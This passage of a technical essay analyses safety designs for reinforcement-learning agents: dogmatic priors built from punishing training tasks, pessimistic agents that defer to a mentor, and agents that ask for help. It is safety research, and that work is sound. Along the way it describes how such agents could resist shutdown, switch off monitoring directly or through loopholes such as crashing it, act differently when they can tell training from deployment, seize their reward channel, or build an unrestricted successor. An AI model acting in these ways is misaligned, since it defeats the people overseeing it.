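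Program lengths depend on the programming language, so there are many versions of this prior. A learner that only predicts can use any of them, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. A universal prior, which gives every computable world positive weight, can still lead to nearly any behavior.

The indifference prior is a simpler example that applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. Under this prior, the agent believes that a random scrambler changes its actions before they reach the world, so all actions look equally good and its behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. The dogmatic prior is more useful because it lets the designer choose the behavior.

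### The proof

Leike and Hutter scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. They prove that for any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon$ above 0, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which $\pi$'s next action is the only optimal one, provided that the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and that $\pi$'s expected value under $\xi$ is still above $\varepsilon$.

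To prove it, they build a punishing world $\nu$. This world behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. As soon as the agent does anything else, it pays 0 and continues to pay 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every computable world keeps some weight through the second term, so the new prior is still universal. (The weights may add up to less than one.)

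Now suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ and seen some history $h$. The punishing world and the ordinary mixture give $h$ the same probability, because they differ only after a departure. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the balance between them unchanged:

$$P(\nu \mid h) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\,\nu(h)}{\frac{1}{2}\,\nu(h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

If the agent continues with $\pi$, it expects the same value as an ordinary agent would expect from $\pi$, which is above $\varepsilon$ by assumption. If it departs, it gets 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 otherwise. So a departure is worth at most

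$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent assigns the punishing world a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.091 and following it is worth more than 0.1, so the agent follows $\pi$.

This prior rules nothing out and is fairly close to an ordinary one. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any program written for the original language needs only four extra bits in the language that produces the dogmatic prior. The agent still learns as well as an ordinary agent would about whatever happens while it follows $\pi$.

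*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on simulated versions of these agents, includes a small demonstration in which an agent starts in the corner of a grid. The agent loses 1 point per step by waiting, but it believes that the neighboring squares are very probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. The grid has no traps, yet the agent stays in its corner for the whole run and never collects a positive reward. Like the gambler that never tried machine B, it never collects the evidence that would correct its prior.

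### From a prior to training tasks

Successful meta-training makes the task distribution act as the prior, so a trainer could try to build a dogmatic prior out of tasks. Leike and Hutter's argument does not involve training, so the following steps extend their result.

The trainer makes a punishing twin of every task in an ordinary collection. In the twin, a program runs $\pi$ alongside the agent and compares their actions at each step. After the first mismatch, the agent gets a reward of 0 until the episode ends. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the trainer draws a punishing twin about 91% of the time and an ordinary task otherwise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains a version of the proof that likewise gives every world its own punishing twin.

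The share of 91% is enough for any $\pi$ worth more than 0.1, however good the alternatives are. A sensible $\pi$ would usually need far fewer twins. Let $v$ be the value of following $\pi$, $w$ the best value the agent could get by departing in an ordinary task, and $q$ the share of twins. A departure is worth $(1-q)w$ on average, so the agent keeps to $\pi$ if

$$q > 1 - \frac{v}{w}.$$

This is the threshold rule for the button again, with a possible gain of $w - v$ and a possible loss of $v$.

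| Value of following π | Best value of departing in an ordinary task | Share of punishing tasks must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 90% |

The training collection therefore needs few threats to protect a good policy, but it must consist almost entirely of threats to protect a poor one. The two values also change during a task, so a share of twins that was large enough at the start may become too small if the agent learns that $\pi$ is doing badly in the present task and that something else would do well.

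The twins must also look exactly like ordinary tasks until the agent departs from $\pi$. If the comparison program made the twins run slightly slower, a capable agent could get excellent training scores by following $\pi$ in slow tasks and doing whatever earns the most reward in fast ones. It would not have learned a belief about departures in general, so it would be unrestrained in any deployment that happened to run fast.

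### A belief that does not wear off

This kind of caution appeals to safety designers because good luck cannot erode it. Other beliefs about danger fade as an agent survives. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death shrinks toward zero as it survives, even if the risk is real, because the only evidence for the danger would be its death. Suppose an agent is 91% sure that something it does at every step has a 10% chance of destroying it. After it survives 50 steps, its belief has fallen to about 5%. A belief about actions the agent never takes stays at 91% however long it survives.

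The agent also keeps following $\pi$ when $\pi$ is a bad policy. In Leike and Hutter's example, a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit of a sequence and 0 for each wrong one. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent averages 1/3 per bit forever, although random guessing would average 1/2. If $\pi$ is to do nothing, the agent does nothing. Outside information doesn't help as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If an engineer told it that the punishments existed only in training, the message wouldn't count as evidence, because under this prior the agent would be equally likely to hear it in a punishing world. Operators could still correct the agent if $\pi$ includes following their instructions, so a designer would have to build that in from the start.

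However, the restriction disappears if the agent departs from $\pi$ once, perhaps through a motor fault, and then receives any positive reward. The punishing world always gives a reward of exactly 0 after a departure, so its probability drops to zero. The agent then becomes an ordinary reward-maximizer with no special reluctance to depart again. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it applies only to histories in which the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout. A designer could make the belief last longer with twins that delay the punishment, so that it arrives with a chance of 1% at each step after the departure. After 100 unpunished steps, the agent would still be 79% sure that it was in a punishing world, and after 500 steps about 6%. But with this design the agent becomes less cautious the longer it goes unpunished, as it would with an ordinary danger, and a delayed punishment is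 also a weaker deterrent.

### When the agent breaks out

The theorem stops applying when $\pi$'s prospects fall below $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter explain that the agent then has little to lose. This is a problem for safety because a policy's prospects are likely to be poor when something has gone badly wrong.

Shutdown is an especially bad case. Suppose that under $\pi$ the agent lets its operators switch it off, and that in the training tasks an agent earns nothing after being switched off. Complying then earns 0, while resisting earns 0 in a punishing task but perhaps 0.8 per step in an ordinary one. If 9% of tasks are ordinary, the expected reward for resisting is about 0.07 per step. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore resists, even though resistance was punished in 91% of its training tasks. The trainer could avoid this by continuing to give a steady reward after shutdown, as long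 as it exceeds the expected reward for resisting.

Another option is to make $\varepsilon$ smaller. Leike and Hutter prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, some $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep it following $\pi$ until the end. This works because a universal prior always includes some world in which $\pi$ still gets some reward, but a finite collection of training tasks may not. If shutdown gives exactly 0 reward in every task, the agent gains by resisting as long as any ordinary tasks remain in which resistance is rewarded.

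The threat's strength also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that counts only the next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because future punishment can't deter it. For other agents, the punishment need not last forever, but it has to last about as long as they plan ahead. A trainer weakens the threat by using short punishments, or by discounting future rewards steeply when the punishment comes late.

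### Why not deploy the policy itself?

The trainer needs a working copy of $\pi$ to build the twins, and deploying that copy would be simpler and safer than deploying the trained agent. The trained agent does exactly what $\pi$ would do while the restriction holds, so its other abilities add nothing, and they become a risk when the restriction fails.

I can see only weak replies to this if the aim is to fix every action. Perhaps $\pi$ is too slow or expensive to use outside training, for example if it is a committee of experts that discusses each move, but then a trainer could teach a network to imitate the committee. Designers might also want a capable agent to take over when $\pi$ has little expected reward left, but that is when they know least about what the agent will do.

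A more common approach is to let the agent seek reward but penalize it for straying far from a trusted policy. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) examines this approach when the trusted policy is known only through a Bayesian model that predicts it. An agent can stay close to the model without staying close to the policy. The punishing twins would have the same weakness if the trainer had to build them from a model of, say, a careful human, because they would fail to punish some actions the human would never take.

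The better reply is that a designer may need to forbid only a class of actions. Suppose an agent manages a company's computers, and its designer wants it never to switch off the monitoring software. The twins now change nothing until the agent switches off the monitoring, and give a reward of 0 from then on. The proof still works with the best permitted policy in place of $\pi$. The agent never switches off the monitoring as long as it can get more than $(1-q)w$ without doing so, where $w$ is now the best value it could get by switching it off in an ordinary task. Within that limit, the agent can look for the best way to do its job, perhaps doing it better than any existing program could. This is a reason to train an agent instead of deploying a fixed policy.

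For example, suppose an agent earns 0.7 with the monitoring on and 0.8 with it off, and 20% of the training tasks are twins. Switching the monitoring off is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the agent leaves it on. But if a fault in the monitoring software reduces the agent's earnings with monitoring on to 0.3, the agent will switch it off. The designer should therefore check that no ordinary situation makes breaking the rule worth more than following it.

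The narrower restriction also creates loopholes, which a full policy avoids because every departure from it counts. When only a class of actions is forbidden, the agent has a reason to find permitted actions that have the same effect, such as persuading an employee to switch off the monitoring or filling the disk so that the monitoring crashes. The designer can define the class by its effects instead, but then the training program must recognize those effects in every task.

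Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, choose a very broad class, which is anything simple that has never happened before. Their theoretical agent has true rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. Some of the worlds in this prior pay $-L$ forever after a new kind of event. An agent used to good rewards then has little to gain from novelty and a lot to lose. When its prospects look bad, it hands control to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing policy will not be the first to cause an event if

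$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and $C$ is a constant. Every extra bit doubles the loss required, so protection against an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs a loss about a million times larger. The guarantee weakens as the event recurs, so harmless novelties need not stay off limits once a mentor has introduced them.

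This is the closest existing work to using a "bad" prior as a safeguard. The objection that one could just deploy $\pi$ doesn't apply, because the agent acts on its own almost all the time. It has similar drawbacks, though. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve results beyond its mentors' abilities. They also warn that it might create a successor without the restriction, which a mentor might be powerless to stop. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, either.

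### Exploration removes the safeguard

Researchers who regard dogmatism as a defect typically remedy it by making the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) sets out the steps of two such methods. Neither was designed with dogmatic training tasks in mind, but we can easily work out what each would do to an agent with 91% of its belief on punishing twins.

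Thompson sampling draws one world from the posterior, follows the best policy for that world for a while, and then draws again. When the agent draws a punishing twin, it follows $\pi$. But about one draw in 11 is an ordinary world, and then the agent does whatever is best there, as though no punishment were possible. If that means departing from $\pi$, the agent is more likely than not to do so within eight draws.

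The second method, BayesExp, explores whenever the agent expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. Departing from the policy once would reveal whether the agent is in a punishing world. With beliefs of 91% and 9%, the agent expects to gain about 0.44 bits of information from departing. Its posterior doesn't change while it obeys, so the expected gain stays the same. The threshold eventually falls below that gain, and the agent departs.

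Optimistic agents plan for the most favorable world the evidence still allows. They would ignore the punishing twins from the start, because an ordinary world always remains possible. An exploration bonus, extra reward for trying something new, works more gradually. If $\pi$ is worth 0.5 and a departure at most 0.09, a bonus of more than 0.41 is enough to make the agent leave $\pi$.

In a world without real traps, each of these methods permanently ends the restriction, because the first time the agent departs from the policy unpunished, it rules out the world that punishes departures. In a world with real traps, the agent may not survive the test. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely costly or dangerous. They add that an agent stuck in a trap can count as optimal by the usual long-run standard, since no other policy would do better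 from there. A safety designer has little reason to adopt a standard that treats dogmatism as a defect but not falling into a trap.

The conflict concerns exploration after training. During training, the agent has to depart from $\pi$ many times, or it will never experience the punishment and its weights will not reflect it. The designer then has to ensure that the deployed agent no longer takes random actions or seeks novelty for its own sake. An agent restricted in this way cannot discover that a rule is too strict, so someone else has to explore, and in Ebtekar and Cohen's design the mentor does this.

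## Planning for the worst plausible world and deferring to a mentor

An agent with a dogmatic prior is unable to explore, and it abandons its chosen policy when its prospects become poor enough. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that has a mentor from the start and defers to that mentor when its own prospects look hopeless. The agent's caution comes from how it turns beliefs into actions, so its prior need not be especially pessimistic. It plans for the worst of the worlds it considers plausible, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent averages over the worlds it considers possible.

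### How the agent decides

The agent has a prior over a set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far. It has another prior over mentor-models, which are guesses about the mentor's policy. Rewards and the values of policies again lie between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent goes through the same procedure:

1. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Only the steps on which the mentor acted count as evidence about the mentor.
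2. It ranks the world-models from most to least probable and adds them to a list until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
3. For each policy, it finds the listed world in which that policy does worst. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posterior and works out what the mentor would earn if both were true.
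5. If the mentor would earn more than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is 0. Otherwise the agent takes the first action of the policy it picked.

In symbols, the policy from step 3 is

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the list of worlds at time $t$ and $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$ after the history $h$.

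When β is close to 0, the list contains only the most probable world, and the agent plans as if that world were certain. Raising β toward 1 adds remote possibilities to the list. Cohen and Hutter deliberately stop short of including every conceivable world. They report that Chris Gaskett found in 2003 experiments that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### One decision

Suppose the agent looks after a company's servers. It can keep the old software or install a new kind of update, and it considers four worlds possible.

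| World-model | Posterior | Value of keeping the old software | Value of installing the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the update works very well | 50% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: the update works, and the old software is getting worse | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C: the update breaks the servers | 15% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D: the servers will fail whatever happens | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Let β be 0.9. Worlds A and B cover only 80%, so the agent adds C, which brings the total to 95%, and ignores D. Installing the update is worth least in C (0.1), and keeping the old software is worth least in B (0.5), so the agent plans to keep the old software. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would install the update, which is worth about 0.71 on average, compared with 0.54 for the old software.

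The agent then decides whether to ask the mentor. Suppose that the agent thinks there is a 40% chance the mentor would install the update, and that the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2. If the agent draws world A and a mentor who installs the update, the mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the agent's 0.5. The margin is smaller than 0.4 one time in five, so the agent asks in a fifth of these cases. Over all possible draws, it asks about 8% of the time.

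If the agent asks and the mentor installs the update successfully, the agent gets evidence that it would never have collected alone. Suppose the probability of success was 90% in A, 80% in B, 10% in C and 0 in D. The posterior is now about 64% for A, 34% for B and 2% for C. A and B together cover 98%, so C drops off the list. The worst-case value of installing rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and the agent will install the next such update by itself.

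With β at 0.7, the list would have contained only A and B, and the agent would have installed the update immediately. With β at 0.96, the list would also have included D. Both options would then have had a worst-case value of 0, and the agent would have asked the mentor.

The algorithm in the paper's appendix is more pessimistic than the definition because it picks a worst world separately for each step of a plan, while the definition picks one worst world for the whole plan. For example, one plausible world might give a reward of 1 today and 0 tomorrow, and another 0 today and 1 tomorrow. The total is 1 in either world, so the worst case by the definition is 1. The algorithm takes the 0 from each world and gets a total of 0. An agent that ran it would have lower worst-case values and ask for help more often.

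### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor approaches 0. These results hold for any β below 1. They require that the true world and the mentor's true policy be among the agent's models, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some small positive number.

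The argument relies on world-models losing probability when they keep predicting wrongly. The models left on the list must eventually be right about the results of whatever the agent does, or regularly sees the mentor do. Suppose the mentor's policy remained clearly better than the agent's. The agent would keep drawing models that showed the difference, so it would keep deferring to the mentor and observing the results. Eventually even the worst-case model on the list would give the mentor's policy its correct value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, it would then do at least as well as the mentor.

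The agent can keep asking the mentor indefinitely even if its probability of asking approaches 0. If the chance of asking at step $t$ were $1/t$, the agent would ask about 14 times in its first million steps and would keep asking after that, at longer and longer intervals.

Matching a mentor is a modest goal for an ideal agent, but trying to act optimally in every computable world requires the kind of exploration that Cohen and colleagues had already shown is ruinous.

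### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety result is that, for any event $E$ simple enough to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause $E$ unless the mentor has caused it first. An event can be anything a program could recognize from the history up to the latest action, such as the monitoring software being off.

To guard against $E$, a designer needs only an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognize it, and does not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. In a forum post explaining the work under the same title, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) gave the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

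The proof uses a punishing world like the one in Leike and Hutter's argument. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays 0 forever. If $E$ is simple enough, $\mu_E$ is among the agent's world-models. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays where the prior set it.
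2. As long as the posterior of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, it must be on the agent's list. The listed worlds cover more than β, which leaves too little probability outside the list to hold $\mu_E$.
3. With $\mu_E$ on the list, any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none has, the agent asks the mentor.
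4. The agent can therefore cause $E$ only if the posterior of $\mu_E$ falls to $1-\beta$ or below, which requires strong evidence against the true world. Such evidence is rarely that misleading. The probability that the true world's posterior ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever multiplying the stake by $c$.

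Together these steps give the bound

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of the punishing world $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$, so their product is the prior probability of the punishing world. If $c_E = 0.01$ and $w(\mu) = 0.1$, the product is 0.001. With β = 0.9999, the posterior of the punishing world would have to fall tenfold before the agent could cause $E$, so the guarantee is 90%. With β = 0.95, which may sound cautious, the formula gives 1 − 50, which guarantees nothing. In this example, there is no guarantee for any β up to 0.999.

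The mentor can improve these numbers by acting alone at first while the agent watches. The agent's posterior after this period serves as its new prior. If this raises $w(\mu)$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the guarantee at β = 0.9999 rises from 90% to about 99%. Complicated events are harder to guard against because the punishing world needs a longer program. Under a prior like AIXI's, each extra bit in that program requires halving $1-\beta$ to keep the same guarantee.

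The theorem covers only the action that immediately causes $E$. As michaelcohen points out, "taking an action that will eventually lead to $E$" is also an event, but a program may need far more computation to recognize it.

In one of the paper's examples, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent picks heads more than half of the time, however close β is to 1. An observer testing the agent's choices for a slight bias will therefore eventually become 99% sure that they do not come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone. Reaching that certainty is itself an unprecedented event. If the event is simple enough for the theorem to apply, a very pessimistic agent probably won't take the step that completes it. The mentor must then take that step, after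 the agent's earlier choices have made it possible for a single step to complete the event. This is harmless with coins, where it is even good that the agent earns more than its mentor, but with a real danger, a mentor could trigger a disaster by doing something that had always been safe before.

### Averaging and worst-case choice

The dogmatic agent and the pessimistic agent both avoid $E$ because a possible world punishes it, but the probability they must assign to that world is very different. Suppose causing $E$ is worth 1 in ordinary worlds. By the threshold rule for punishing twins, a Bayes-optimal agent with a safe policy worth 0.5 refuses only if the punishing world has a probability above 50%. If the safe policy is worth 0.01, the probability must be above 99%. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.999 refuses in both cases if the probability is above 0.1%, because gains in better worlds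 don't affect the worst case.

A dogmatic agent may resist shutdown if complying would earn it nothing. A pessimistic agent in the same position also expects 0 from complying, but it expects 0 from resisting too if the worlds it considers plausible include one that punishes resistance. Since resisting offers no expected gain, the agent asks the mentor, who can choose to comply. This requires the mentor to be reachable at that moment.

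The drawback is that the agent ignores how much it could gain and mostly ignores degrees of danger. With β = 0.999, a 0.11% chance of losing everything outweighs any benefit, while a 0.09% chance may be left off the list and have no effect. Averaging over possible worlds has no such threshold, and it lets absurd possibilities offset one another. A pessimistic agent must instead plan for a strange and hostile world if it finds that world just plausible enough.

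An averaging agent can show much of the same caution if the losses are large enough. Suppose the punishing world has a probability of 0.1%, and $E$ leads to a loss of 500 in that world instead of a reward of 0. Causing $E$ is then worth 0.999 − 0.5, or 0.499, on average, so the agent prefers the safe 0.5. Ebtekar and Cohen used this approach in their later design. They also proved that the agent's total shortfall compared with its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks to 0.

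### What training tasks could reproduce

Some of this design carries over to meta-training. A task distribution can supply the beliefs and the punishing worlds, but a trainer has to build those worlds. The theoretical agent automatically gets one for every simple event. A task generator could come closer to that coverage by picking a random kind of event in each task and punishing it. The tasks can also include a mentor, so that the agent learns when asking is useful.

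The worst-case rule is harder to transfer, though averaging can sometimes imitate it for a single decision problem. Minimax regret methods rely on a similar link between averaging and the worst case. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) states that if the game between the agent and an adversarial nature has a value, meaning neither side gains by moving second, the best worst-case policy is also optimal for some prior. A trainer could look for that prior and sample tasks from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that worst-case priors are harder to specify for sequences of decisions than for simple estimates.

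However, the algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix picks a worst world for each step separately, and no single prior may fit all of those choices. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and the agent will face two gambles. Each pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and refusing pays 0.1. The first gamble fails in world 1, and the second fails in world 2. An agent that runs this algorithm with both worlds on its list plans for each gamble to fail and refuses both. An agent that followed the definition would not refuse both, because one of them is sure to succeed. A Bayes-optimal agent refuses the first gamble only if world 1 has a probability above 90%, and the second only if world 2 does. Refusing the first gamble gives the agent no new evidence, so its probabilities stay the same, and they can't both be above 90%. No mix of these tasks will therefore make an average-maximizing agent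 refuse both gambles, and the trainer would also have to increase the losses.

Training on the worst tasks with CVaR comes closer to producing a pessimistic agent, but it still falls short because it judges the agent by its total reward over a whole task. Suppose half of all tasks are poor ones in which the agent can earn only 0.1. In a rich task, the agent has already earned 0.4 and can either earn another 0.4 safely or risk all its future reward on a gamble. If the gamble fails, its total is still 0.4, well above what it can earn in a poor task, so optimizing for the worst 10% of tasks gives it no reason to refuse. A pessimistic agent would refuse because it considers only future reward, and the gamble's worst case is 0.

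In a later post, *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen proposes moving the worst-case choice into training. An adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting past observations almost as well as the best model does. The agent trains inside this model and acts in the real world, and the new data constrain the adversary in the next round. For example, if every lie in the data led to punishment, the adversary could choose a world where lies no human would detect also lead to punishment. The agent could then try such lies in training and learn to avoid them, so they would not be new to it later.

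This is a kind of training distribution, but it keeps changing as evidence comes in. An agent that adapts without changing its weights has no adversary to update its worst case after deployment, so it would have to learn the worst-case rule itself, but ordinary meta-training rewards the best average performance.

### What the guarantees assume

The most basic assumption is that the true world is among the agent's models. For the theoretical agent this is mild, because the set can include every world that a program could simulate. A practical agent with a small set might find that all its plausible worlds share the same mistake, and then the worst of them is no protection. (Infra-Bayesian agents, which also plan for worst cases, are meant to work without this assumption.)

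Nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models. The algorithm in the appendix plans by checking every possible sequence of actions and outcomes up to some horizon. If a reward loses 1% of its weight with each step of delay and values must be accurate to 0.01, the agent has to look 459 steps ahead. With only two actions and two possible outcomes per step, that is more than $10^{276}$ sequences for each decision.

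The performance results also hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in such general worlds, and traps rule out the usual kind. Later work, such as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), obtains guarantees in more restricted settings for agents that ask for help. The safety bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. A cautious agent should have the stronger guarantee on safety, but it could still be safe and not very useful for a very long time.

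The mentor also has to be trustworthy, but mentoring is easier than supervising. A supervisor has to recognize a dangerous series of actions in time to stop it, while Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to avoid carrying one out by accident, which may be easy if the series is long and complicated.

### A version that runs

Cohen advised a team at AI Safety Camp, a program for newcomers to AI safety research, that built a simplified agent called DistQL. It uses no world-models and extends Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the future reward of each action in each situation, called a Q-value. DistQL keeps a distribution over each Q-value and judges an action by a low point in that distribution, always below the median. An action the agent knows little about should have a wide distribution, so its low point will be poor even if its average is good.

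The team tested DistQL in a small grid world with random elements and cliffs around the edge. Stepping over a cliff brought a reward of 0 forever, as causing $E$ does in the punishing world. The mentor moved at random but never over the edge. The agent gradually stopped asking the mentor for help, eventually earned more reward than the mentor, and never fell off.

This shows that combining pessimism with a mentor can work in practice, at least on a small scale. However, a mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, and the safety theorem does not apply to an agent without world-models. DistQL's caution also depends on how wide its distributions are. If it started with a narrow, favorable estimate for an untried action, it would take that action without asking the mentor.

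Other researchers have approximated the set of plausible worlds with neural networks. *Learning to be cautious* uses an ensemble of networks to represent what the agent doesn't know and optimizes for the less favorable possibilities. Its tasks range from single choices to simulated driving. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) treats a world-model as plausible if it is within a certain margin of the best estimate, and the margin is wider where the agent has less data.

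### Too cautious to be useful?

Cohen himself raised the main doubt about the design, writing in his post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to make people confident in its safety, and that it might never become much better than a human. Practical approximations might also invalidate the safety results. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, who was summarizing it for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that any method that knows nothing about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. Shah noted that the agent might always defer to its mentor if β is high.

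Cohen and Hutter answer informally that people miss a great many patterns that are 99% likely to be real. An agent that is 99% pessimistic could use those patterns to outperform a human mentor, which an imitator could not be expected to do. However, the earlier example needed a β of 0.9999 to guarantee just 90%, and far fewer patterns are 99.99% certain.

Cohen does suggest that some dangers require much less pessimism. Suppose an agent has two explanations for its rewards. In one, they depend on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other, on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An averaging agent might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent would leave it alone as long as the first explanation is on its list, because in that world seizing the keyboard would upset the operators and earn little. Since the first explanation is fairly natural, it should make the list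 without an extreme β.

*Safety cases for pessimism* suggests limiting the drawbacks further by making the agent pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether it is lying, and letting it average over everything else. The post also argues that an agent hampered by too much pessimism fails gracefully. That is true when the agent can safely do nothing, but less so when, for example, it is already flying a plane.

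*"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* raises the separate problem that nobody has a principled way to set β. The best value may vary between situations, and some values could be disastrous. In the post's example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, which might either start a launch or cancel one. If the agent's list includes both possibilities and either mistake would end all reward, pressing and not pressing are each worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent asks its mentor. If the list includes only one possibility, the agent acts on it, and β may determine whether the list includes one or both. The safety bound is little help in choosing β because it depends on $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$, which a designer who does not know the true world cannot calculate.

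As for Shah's worry, Cohen and Hutter's results rule out an agent that defers at every step, since the probability of asking approaches 0 for any β below 1. But a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting on its own, and the theorems don't limit how many.

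## How much help a cautious agent must ask for

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on a mentor. Without one, a cautious agent may never try an action that would have brought full reward forever, and a bold agent may try one that ends all reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can solve it by asking a mentor one question, but an agent in the real world keeps meeting new situations, and asking about each of them would save the mentor little or no work.

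### Small risks that add up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how rare the questions can become. At each step, their agent receives an input that describes its situation, and it either acts or lets the mentor choose the action. The payoff of an action is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is therefore a product,

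$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ the action and $\mu_t$ the payoff at step $t$. A product is much less forgiving than an average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as runs get longer. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people learn whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

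The agent can save questions only if the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. If the agent is in situation $x$ and copies what the mentor would do in $x'$, the payoff changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two.

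Even with this assumption, the first theorem is a negative result. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approaches 0, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. Plaut and colleagues (2025) write in the published version that an agent either asks at a linear rate (on some fixed share of steps forever) or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe.

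The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. With a million steps, 1,000 questions, about 32,000 sections and $L = 1$, the agent has no answers for at least 97% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, but the agent makes about 484,000 of them, so its chance of survival is 2%. With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance falls to about 4 in a million.

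### Mentors who follow a pattern

The negative result depends on a mentor with a separate rule for each of an ever-growing number of sections, but real mentors are usually more regular. Suppose a mentor runs a machine below a certain temperature and stops it above that temperature. An agent that knows the mentor follows this kind of rule only has to find that temperature, and each answer from the mentor narrows the range.

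Learning theorists measure this kind of regularity with the VC dimension of a class of policies. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Temperature cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff stops the machine at a low temperature and runs it at a higher one. In the negative example, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

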